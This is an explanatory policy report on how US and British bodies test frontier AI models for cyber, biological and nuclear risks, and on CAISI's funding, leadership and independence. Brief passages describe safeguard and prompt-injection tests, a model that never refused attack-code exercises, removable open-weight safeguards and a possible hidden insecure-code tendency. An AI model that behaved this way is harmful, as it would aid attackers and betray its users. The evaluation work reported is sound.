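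The institute's tests are also becoming too easy. No model could complete its expert-level hacking puzzles before April 2025, but Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of them a year later. In another set of tasks, only six would take a human expert eight hours or more, and the newer models solved nearly all of those. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of cyber task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend so far that the tasks were too short to measure them properly. The institute is now building test networks with active defences.

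### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biology tests have relied heavily on written questions, and models now outperform experts on some of them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models' knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work. The private study, run mainly by researchers at Active Site in Massachusetts, is the largest publicly reported trial of its kind.

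The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked for eight weeks, in up to 39 sessions of four hours each, on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

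Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). One more success in the AI group would have made the results almost equal, so the difference is not evidence that AI made people worse at the tasks.

The trial is also weak evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would succeed. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

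The partial results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through most of the intermediate steps. The researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

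Participants struggled to get good help from the models, which often produced incorrect DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Beginners have little way of spotting such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

The trial directly measured uplift, the added ability AI gives people, by comparing AI users with similar people who had the internet but no AI. The effect was small, so the models available then probably did not give untrained people very large uplift. Blocked answers probably don't explain the small effect, because the models ran without safety classifiers.

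The newest models in the trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which both became available partway through it, in August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But a trained biologist with a 2026 model might get much more help than these beginners did, and an agency would need a new trial to find out.

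### A nuclear filter built from secret knowledge

Anthropic and the NNSA found a way to use the agency's expertise on nuclear weapons without giving the company secret design information.

NNSA staff first spent a year red-teaming Anthropic's Claude models in a secure setting. Wendin Smith, an NNSA official, told Axios that the agency's expertise made it uniquely suited to such tests (*Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, 2024). The NNSA then used what it learned to write a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list's classification low enough to share it with Anthropic.

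Anthropic then used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones. The company could not share its users' conversations with the government for testing, so it generated artificial ones from NNSA examples. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's labels were right, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

The test set contained more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labeled 96.2 percent of the prompts correctly.

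The only mistakes were missed concerning weapons prompts, which were 3.8 percent of all prompts and 5.2 percent of the concerning prompts. These figures imply that about 73 percent of the prompts were concerning (3.8 divided by 5.2). Conversations about nuclear weapons are rare in real use, so the rate of false alarms matters much more there than it did in the test.

If the set had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, which is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 percent of harmless nuclear conversations would have about a one-in-eleven chance of flagging none of 80. It would produce about 30,000 false alarms in a million such conversations.

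The classifier raised false alarms in real use. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported in August that Anthropic had begun running it on a limited amount of Claude traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing them. Anthropic says that a second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic judged that the classifier worked well on real traffic but gave no error rate for that traffic.

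Even a perfect filter would address only part of the nuclear risk. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from the AI companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, argues that physical barriers and mature security already limit how much AI can add to that risk. The industry has an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion is consistent with the difficulty of obtaining enriched uranium or plutonium. Some members of Congress still want a permanent testing programme, and in July 2026 they introduced a bipartisan House bill that would require the NNSA to set one up, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026).

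### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI has published much more about Chinese models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to do so, according to a NIST announcement reprinted by Quality Digest. Many of these models are also open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, so CAISI can run them on its own servers without the developer's permission.

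| Model and date, newest first | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, July 2026 (updated August) | 41 tasks in writing attack code; the British simulated network | Well below the best American models at both |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Nine benchmarks of ability, plus tests of safeguards and security | Overall ability similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five subjects | About eight months behind the best American models |
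| Kimi K2 Thinking, a model released in November 2025 | Cyber, software, science and mathematics | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | 19 benchmarks, with four American models for comparison | The best American model did better than the best DeepSeek model |

The Kimi K3 assessment was a joint project with the British institute. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, a public set of tasks built around real flaws in browser software, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The best models reached the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker take over the target, on about 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 reached it on none.

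On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It still finished the whole attack once, so UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks when someone directed it to and gave it access. Three months earlier, no model except Mythos Preview had managed that. The two institutes could run only a few of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they called their results preliminary.

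CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused during ten practical exercises in writing attack code. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. In other tests, CAISI checked whether hidden instructions in emails and documents could take over a model working as an agent. None of the publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2.

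CAISI cautions that even good safeguards offer limited protection in an open-weight model, because anyone who runs it on their own machines can get around them. Testing a Chinese open-weight model also leads to fewer fixes than testing a closed American one. The government can warn people about the model, but it can't make a Chinese company withdraw files that others have already copied.

The claim that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind depends on how CAISI combined its tests. It used item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. Here the models are the students. If a model's ability is θ and a task's difficulty is δ, the model's chance of solving the task is:

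1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI converted the abilities into points, with each 400-point increase representing ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and GPT-5.5 about 1,260. That 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so it would solve a task about 93 percent of the time if DeepSeek V4 Pro solved it half the time. GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, scored closest to DeepSeek V4 Pro.

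According to DeepSeek's own figures, the model performs as well as American models only two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software repair, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and keeps private, they scored 44 and 78 percent. The wider gap on PortBench is consistent with developers having trained on the public test or tuned their models to it, but the two tests also measure different skills.

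CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it could not pick those on which DeepSeek did worst. But it also chose to weight the five subjects equally, and a different weighting could change the eight-month figure. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI's chart shows the gap between American and Chinese models widening, while an index from the company Artificial Analysis shows it roughly constant.

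DeepSeek V4 Pro was also cheaper than a comparable American model on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared costs. Low cost could matter for security because an attacker with a cheaper model can afford more attempts.

Benchmarks may miss other problems. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models can behave differently or have different security weaknesses, and that ordinary evaluations may not detect these differences. For example, a math test would not reveal a hidden tendency to write insecure code for certain users.

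### Thresholds set by companies and by the government

Companies also decide for themselves when a model is too dangerous to release or needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, required stronger safeguards for models that reached levels of dangerous capability the company had defined.

When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it announced a different kind of limit. It aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. To meet this aim, the company removed cyber-related material from the model's training. The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the changes, but it still did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside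 the company has verified these figures.

Moonshot's limit rises when another company releases a better hacking model. Moonshot can then release a stronger model without breaking its promise, even though defenders may be no better prepared. A fixed threshold, such as a given success rate against a defended network, would not rise this way.

Outsiders can't check whether the government's threshold for a covered frontier model is fixed, because the process that sets it is classified. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. She proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't rely on money from AI developers, assess the models before the agencies make the final decision. She accepts that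 this would take extra time and resources.

Independent assessors could also guard against someone repeating a ten-attempt test until the model happens to land on the side of the threshold they want. A company eager to release its model has a reason to do this, and so does an agency that wants early access to it. Fixing the number of attempts in advance and reporting all of them would make this much harder, even if the threshold stayed secret.

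## Can the government's AI testing centre judge models independently?

CAISI depends on AI companies for access to their unreleased models, and in 2026 White House officials decided what it could publish. No law establishes it, its budget is about $10 million a year, and it still had no permanent director in November 2026. Its scientists' conclusions about American models may be sound, but outsiders have little way to check them.

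### Three names in three years

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at an AI safety summit in Britain. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024, according to *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference entry. The institute had no power to regulate companies.

The AI Safety Institute's future became uncertain when Trump returned to office. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported in May that a draft press release gave the renamed body largely the same responsibilities. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then dropped "safety" from the name. On 3 June he announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*.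 A week earlier he had described a more practical purpose, saying that companies and customers wanted somewhere to ask whether anyone had checked a model, but "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

In 2026 the centre adopted its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump decided to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in official usage.

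The centre's security mission is narrower than it was under Biden, who had also asked it to test whether models might act on their own. NIST's web page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, now gives the centre's focus as "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" allow for other tests, but leaving autonomous behaviour off the list is odd in a year when AI agents broke into real companies' systems.

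CAISI also has duties that have little to do with safety. It compares American models with foreign ones and looks for hidden weaknesses in those from rival countries. It is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and to help secure American dominance of international standards. These duties give it a conflict of interest, because a harsh public finding about an American model could help a foreign government justify regulating that model.

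### What the companies agreed to

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. NIST was to receive access to the companies' major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service. The American and British institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet together, in the first joint evaluation by the two governments.

The agreements did not require anyone to tell the public about the tests. Some secrecy is justified because companies would show officials less if details of unreleased products might leak. But if CAISI recommended a fix and the company ignored it, the public might never know.

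The first agreements also left out other leading developers. In May 2026 CAISI announced that it would work with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported in June that White House officials had then told CAISI to take the announcement down. The work seems to have continued, because in July Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* still listed all three among the companies CAISI worked with, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. The list did not include Meta, but it may have been incomplete.

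CAISI also has agreements outside the industry. NIST lists a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, and another with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government. Under the second agreement, CAISI supports the evaluation of AI systems when agencies buy them. A company could lose sales after a poor result, so this work may give CAISI some influence that it lacks when it tests a model before release.

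Testing is voluntary, so a company can stop cooperating at any time. Suppose CAISI finds that an unreleased model is very good at attacking hospitals' networks, and the developer stops sharing it. CAISI cannot block the release. It could test the public version afterwards, as any customer could, but it would not have access to the version without system-level safeguards, and its findings would come too late to help the developer fix the problem before release. Under Biden's reporting duty, officials would at least have received the results of the company's own tests, but that duty ended in January 2025.

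Other parts of the government can put pressure on a company that withdraws from testing. The Commerce Department showed this in June 2026, when it temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic. CAISI's scientists do not control such restrictions, but a company that fears them might cooperate for that reason rather than because it trusts the tests.

### Money and staff

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to the Associated Press investigation *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026). The British figure in the table is a rough estimate from that ratio.

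| Budget or proposal | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2024 to 2026 | $10 million |
| House bill as the Science Committee approved it, June 2026 | $20 million |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | About $80 million |
| House bill as reported in November 2026, for 2027 to 2029 | $100 million |

If one specialist cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, CAISI's budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said people with the right skills can easily earn more at a private company, so he wanted CAISI to recruit them for limited "tours of duty".

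Testing is also taking more work as companies sell more agents. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that older methods looked only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An evaluator who does not check every step can miss a serious mistake the agent made before booking the right flight.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has sponsored a bill to write CAISI into law. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte had proposed raising the budget to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because he could not yet say exactly what CAISI would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the increase. By 24 November the bill included the $100 million, according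 to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish, since a commerce secretary can't close an office that Congress has required by law. But the bill had not passed the House by late November. Republicans hoped to pass it before the new Congress, with its Democratic majority, met on 3 January. After that date, supporters would have to start again with a new bill. Even if the current bill passes, Congress has to provide the money in separate spending legislation.

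CAISI has wide support, but its future could become tied to a more divisive proposal. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte said in September that Congress could combine his AI bills for a single vote in December. The original draft of that package would also override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. This provision has drawn the most opposition. A member who wants a stronger CAISI could still vote against the package to protect state laws.

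The centre's leadership has been less stable than its budget. In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher became director, and within days the White House asked him to resign. According to the Hindustan Times, some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. Choosing a director from a company that CAISI tests raises a fair question about conflicts of interest. But if the officials were right, removing him over that feud was a poor way to address the concern.

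His successor, Chris Fall, had worked at the Energy Department during Trump's first term. He left after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director in July, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Raman was still doing both jobs when the Associated Press published its account in November.

### What CAISI may publish

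In June 2026, Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. The Hindustan Times attributes this to people familiar with the matter. CAISI continued to test models and share its findings inside the government.

The instruction was partly about who controls testing. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and they resented Cairncross's growing influence. OpenAI urged the administration to preserve CAISI's power. OpenAI may respect CAISI's work, but it may also fear that security officials would be quicker than a civilian agency to delay a release.

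CAISI published some assessments after the instruction, so the Associated Press was too broad when it wrote in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July, more than a month after the instruction, and the centre later published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute. It has also issued guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing.

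GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are both Chinese, so CAISI took little political risk in Washington by publishing its assessments of them. The assessments include American models mainly for comparison. Readers can learn where a Chinese model's safeguards fail, but they get no comparable account of what CAISI found in an unreleased American model. CAISI's findings on Chinese models may be accurate, but their publication is weak evidence that it could publish unfavourable findings about an American one.

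Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press. On 3 August, five Democratic senators also wrote to the administration about the wider process for restricting access to models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that they asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days and argued that a "black-box" process could push customers towards Chinese models.

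In a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, Cairncross's office agreed in September to give the non-profit Protect Democracy Project documents on the voluntary testing framework, but then declined to produce key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Reporting to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from reprisals, and the article does not name the office. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI.

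An earlier report makes the claim more credible. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a story in The Information in which a White House official said three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The official said the move was needed because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage CAISI, which would have been around the time the White House removed CAISI's director.

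The two accounts differ on how many people were involved and whether they would change offices. Together they are good evidence that White House aides were becoming more involved in running CAISI, but neither shows that anyone altered a test result. Cairncross left in November, so it is unclear who would now fill his role in the arrangement.

Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that would embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objects to treating model safety mainly as a national security matter. He argues that this encourages secrecy and draws attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

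Supporters of the arrangement think it could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Their argument has some merit, because a small office several levels below the commerce secretary is easy to overlook. Trump left CAISI out of the section on AI threats in his June memorandum on national security uses of AI. If Kratsios relied on CAISI's findings every week, he would have a reason to defend it when other agencies tried to take over its work. He already favours a larger budget for CAISI, although only Congress can provide one.

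Being formally part of the Commerce Department had not protected CAISI. Before the reported change, White House officials removed a director, had an announcement taken down and stopped publication. Informal reporting could still make things worse, because a scientist asked by phone for a milder conclusion may have no written instruction to show an inspector or a congressional committee.

Britain's experience suggests that a testing body can be close to government and still publish its results. The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which belongs to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. But it published detailed results for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI has similar ties to government, as it develops tests with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

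Money explains part of the difference, since the British institute can afford to build test networks and write up the results. The British government also has less to lose, because the companies behind the most capable models are mostly American. A damaging report on Claude would be awkward for ministers who want Anthropic to invest in Britain, but their policy does not depend on American dominance in AI.

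When the two institutes test a model together, as they did with Kimi K3, British officials also have the results, which makes it harder for anyone in Washington to change them unnoticed.

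## Who has coordinated AI security policy in the White House since 2025?

Officials outside the National Security Council staff led much of AI security policy in 2026. Two of them, Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, ran their own offices, and senior CAISI staff were due to report to them. The NSC was still formally at the centre, but it had fewer staff, and the national security adviser was also secretary of state. The officials who led dealings with AI companies disagreed about how much to ask of them. In October, Trump handed the problem to a temporary task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

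### The NSC under Waltz and Rubio

Trump's rules of 20 January 2025 kept the council's basic job, repeating the purpose set out in the 1947 law (Pompilio, *Trump Releases Memo on Organization of the National Security Council*, 2025). On paper, a dispute about an AI model could still move up through the committees to the president, as it could under Biden.

Mike Waltz, the first national security adviser of Trump's second term, held the job until May 2025. Trump removed him after he accidentally added the editor of *The Atlantic* to a group chat in which senior officials discussed military plans for Yemen, according to PJ Media's *Trump Leaves His New National Security Advisor in Stitches* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio then served as acting adviser for about 16 months, becoming the first person since Henry Kissinger to hold both posts. In September 2026 Trump signed a commission that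 made the appointment official, and Rubio stayed on as secretary of state, as *Sec. of State Marco Rubio Is Officially Trump's National Security Advisor* (Curtis, 2026) also reported.

The commission probably made little practical difference, since Rubio was already running the staff. His holding both jobs matters more, because the national security adviser chairs the Principals Committee and the departments depend on him to put their views to the president fairly. As secretary of state, Rubio also represents one of those departments. If the principals were arguing over whether foreign allies should get early access to an American model, the State Department would have a strong opinion and Rubio would be chairing the meeting. The arrangement makes it harder for the State Department and the NSC staff to run rival policies, but it also leaves Rubio with very little time. In the week his appointment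 became official, Trump told the United Nations that Rubio was handling negotiations with Cuba.

The NSC staff cuts began in the month Waltz left. The plan to halve the staff would leave roughly 175 people to cover all national security issues. Trump had already dismissed several NSC officials in April 2025, reportedly including David Feith, the senior director for technology and national security. Feith held much the same job that Tarun Chhabra had held under Biden.

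It is unclear how many technology specialists remained after the cuts, but the number may matter less than it seems. A handful of people on Biden's NSC staff were able to push through the 2022 chip controls because they eventually persuaded the national security adviser. A similar group in 2026 would have needed the attention of an adviser who was also running American diplomacy.

### Sacks, Kratsios and the AI Action Plan

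For the first part of the term, the best-known AI official in the White House was David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump made his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The press called him the AI czar. Sriram Krishnan, also a technology investor, worked with him as a senior policy adviser on AI. Kratsios ran the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, which Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio all signed, Rubio in his role as national security adviser. The NSC therefore had at least a formal part in the administration's main AI strategy. A year later the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet, described the plan as a call to examine and remove "onerous regulations". That is a fair summary of its politics, but the plan also contained several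 security tasks:

- CAISI was to assess frontier models for national security risks together with their developers, and to examine Chinese models for hidden weaknesses.
- The Department of Homeland Security was to set up a centre where companies and agencies could share information about AI-related threats to critical infrastructure.
- Research institutions with federal funding were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers.
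- Commerce and other agencies were to explore ways of checking where advanced chips end up after export.

The first task led to CAISI's published work on Chinese models. The full list is close to what Biden's officials wanted, although Sacks and Kratsios emphasized removing rules far more.

Sacks and Krishnan have both left those posts, but Sacks remained influential because he stayed in contact with Trump. He argues that virtually any guardrail would concentrate power in a few large AI companies and help China overtake the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*. He also thinks that existing liability law gives companies enough reason to prevent harm. That argument is stronger when a bank loses money to a hacked system than when the harm is diffuse, such as when a foreign intelligence service uses a stolen model undetected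 for years.

### The struggle over the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was so good at finding unknown software flaws that the company could share it only with trusted partners. Trump's advisers split over how to respond. Most of what the public knows about the split comes from officials who spoke anonymously to The Straits Times and other outlets and may have wanted to make their own side look good.

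Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Cairncross, then National Cyber Director, wanted stronger protections. Bessent called in the heads of large Wall Street firms to hear how exposed they were. His interest makes sense because banks run on old, interconnected software. Cairncross helped lead the government's response to Mythos and stayed in touch with cybersecurity specialists who were alarmed by the model. According to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, worked behind the scenes with Bessent to encourage some oversight. Kratsios and Sacks shared the industry's view that rules could stifle innovation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was also wary of new regulation, according to Curi.

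Early drafts of the executive order would have forced companies to share their models with the government before release. Before serious drafting began, Vice President JD Vance and others had floated using the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to impose a reporting duty, to make companies disclose information and work with security agencies. Late in the process, Sacks called Trump and asked him to drop a draft he thought was too restrictive. Trump dropped it and told reporters in mid-May that it "could have been a blocker". He signed a voluntary version on 2 June.

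A phone call decided what happened to the earlier draft, regardless of which committees had considered it. Presidents are entitled to take advice from anyone, but an agency that had spent weeks on the draft would have learned that winning the argument in a meeting was not enough. Company lobbyists would also have learned whom to call to influence a decision.

The two camps were not fixed. Bessent helped to draft plans for an independent body that would vet AI models, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. Companies would help to set its safety standards. The proposal was still a draft in September. In October, however, he called AI leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist and said that the people at the labs "have to accept responsibility", according to The Straits Times' *US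 AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. These positions are compatible if Bessent wants the industry to mostly police itself under government supervision.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had played a smaller part in the order, but he controlled export licences and CAISI. Within weeks of the signing he used export controls against Anthropic, and both Anthropic and OpenAI then treated Trump's voluntary order as compulsory. By the summer of 2026 a company with a powerful new model therefore had reason to worry about the views of Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick, none of whom reported to the others.

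The NSC staff's role in these months is less clear. Reporters traced the main moves between April and August to departments and to other White House advisers. Cairncross, one of the officials leading the response, worked closely with Rubio, the head of the NSC staff, according to the Hindustan Times. That doesn't establish whether Rubio's staff sat in on talks with the companies. The news coverage doesn't show that they stayed out either, because an NSC director who writes the options paper for a meeting usually doesn't attract the attention that a treasury secretary does by summoning bankers.

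### The officials named in Executive Order 14409

The text of the June order is firmer evidence than anonymous accounts, because Trump had to list the officials whom agencies must consult. The table is based on the Federal Register text and covers every task for which he named a senior White House official who must be consulted or coordinated with.

| Task | Who carries it out | White House officials named |
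|---|---|---|
| Issue directives to protect civilian federal networks | Homeland Security, through CISA | Budget director, national security adviser, National Cyber Director |
| Set up the clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | National Cyber Director |
| Look for grant money for AI tools that find flaws | Budget director | National Cyber Director |
| Develop the classified test and the voluntary framework for frontier models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; science adviser |
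| Decide which models are covered frontier models | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director, science adviser |

The National Cyber Director appears in all five rows of the table and the national security adviser in one. For frontier models, the agencies were to consult Wiles, the president's most senior aide, through Cairncross. In 2023, Biden had instead put his national security adviser in charge of preparing the memorandum on AI and national security.

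Trump's order gave Rubio no required role in setting up the frontier-model framework, but NSC staff may still have been involved, since the order does not describe the meetings behind it. The National Cyber Director was an obvious choice because the order is mainly about cybersecurity. The NSC's own rules still applied, so if the treasury secretary and the defence secretary had disagreed about the threshold, the question could have gone to the Principals Committee, chaired by Rubio.

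Three days later, in NSPM-11, Trump told the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies, DiMolfetta reported. As in the order, Trump was giving more agencies their own direct contact with the companies, and each new contact added to the work of whoever had to keep the agencies' requests consistent.

Cairncross lost his job in November. A person familiar with the change told the Hindustan Times that Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job, and that replacing him was one of the first tasks of Stephen Miller, the new chief of staff. Cairncross and Wiles, two of the officials who had favoured more oversight, no longer held the posts they had used to pursue it.

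The White House plans to put its cyber teams under the NSC and the Homeland Security Council, which could give the NSC more influence without any change to the order. If the National Cyber Director's office becomes part of the NSC structure, every consultation with the director that the table lists will involve an office within that structure. The national security adviser could then have a say in the threshold for covered models, a role Trump did not give him in June.

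### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on 4 October 2026, five days after six companies signed the Accord. He said it would coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI and consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force was to report to Trump and Wiles, but Miller is now chief of staff, so it presumably reports to him instead of Wiles.

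ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* traces the Force to an executive order of 29 September. However, the order's full text, printed in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, contains no instruction to create a task force. The order renames AI and keeps the existing legal definition for the new term. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force's members adopted a charter at their first official meeting on 15 October. The Force appears to rest on that charter and on Trump's announcement, so a president could easily end it.

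Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, chairs the Force. The charter names three vice chairs, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*: Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and used to work in Silicon Valley. None of these four leaders comes from the NSC staff. Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. Sacks takes part from outside government, as does Condoleezza Rice, who was national security adviser and secretary of state under George W. Bush.

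They divided the work at the first meeting. The table draws on CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* and the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

| Leader | Work |
|---|---|
| Clayton, with the National Cyber Director | Working group on carrying out the Accord |
| Michael | A system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks |
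| Kupor | Risks to critical infrastructure |
| Ferguson | Law enforcement and consumer protection, with the Justice Department and other agencies |
| Sacks | A study of AI risks by the president's council of science and technology advisers |

Findings about jobs and the wider economy are to go to the Department of Labor. Cairncross, one of the two original leaders of the working group on the Accord, left in November. Officials named Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, to succeed him, according to the Hindustan Times.

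According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the risk study covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last subject goes beyond the June order, which applied only to models with strong cyber capabilities. Sacks is an odd choice to lead the study because he has argued against nearly every restriction it could lead to. If he did report a serious danger, though, other sceptics in the administration would find his warning hard to dismiss.

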